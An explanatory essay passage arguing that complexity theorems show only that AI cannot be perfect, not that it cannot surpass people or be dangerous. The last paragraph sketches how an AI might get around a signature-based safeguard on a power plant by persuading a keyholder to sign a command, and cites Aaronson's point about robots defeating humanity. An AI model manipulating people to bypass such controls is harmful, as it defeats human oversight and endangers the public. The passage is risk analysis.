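People who say that complexity limits AI may mean that AI will never be perfect, that it will never be far more capable than people, or that it won't be dangerous. The theorems establish only that it will never be perfect, and for much of ordinary inference and planning even this result depends on conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

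The theorems compare problems rather than agents, so they don't by themselves show whether AI can far surpass people. Ruling that out would require showing both that AI can't exceed some level and that people are already near it. Both are true for some tasks. Nobody can beat a careful opponent at tic-tac-toe, or decrypt a message protected by a one-time pad without the key. Other tasks are computationally hard but still leave plenty of room to surpass people. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, yet in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. For other tasks, researchers can estimate the room for improvement by comparing people's answers with the best possible ones, as in the knapsack experiment.

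The theorems are even less informative about danger. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's point that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours. An AI no more capable than people might still do serious harm if it ran in millions of copies or controlled dangerous equipment. None of this shows that AI will do harm, which depends on its goals, the access people give it and the safeguards around it.

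Hard problems can be part of those safeguards, as Adams hopes, but only where an attacker has no way around them. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without breaking a cipher, such as tampering with computers in the mail, exploiting software bugs and stealing keys. An engineer could build a power plant that obeys only commands with a valid digital signature. If the signature scheme is secure, an AI can't forge a command, but it might persuade someone who has the key to sign one.
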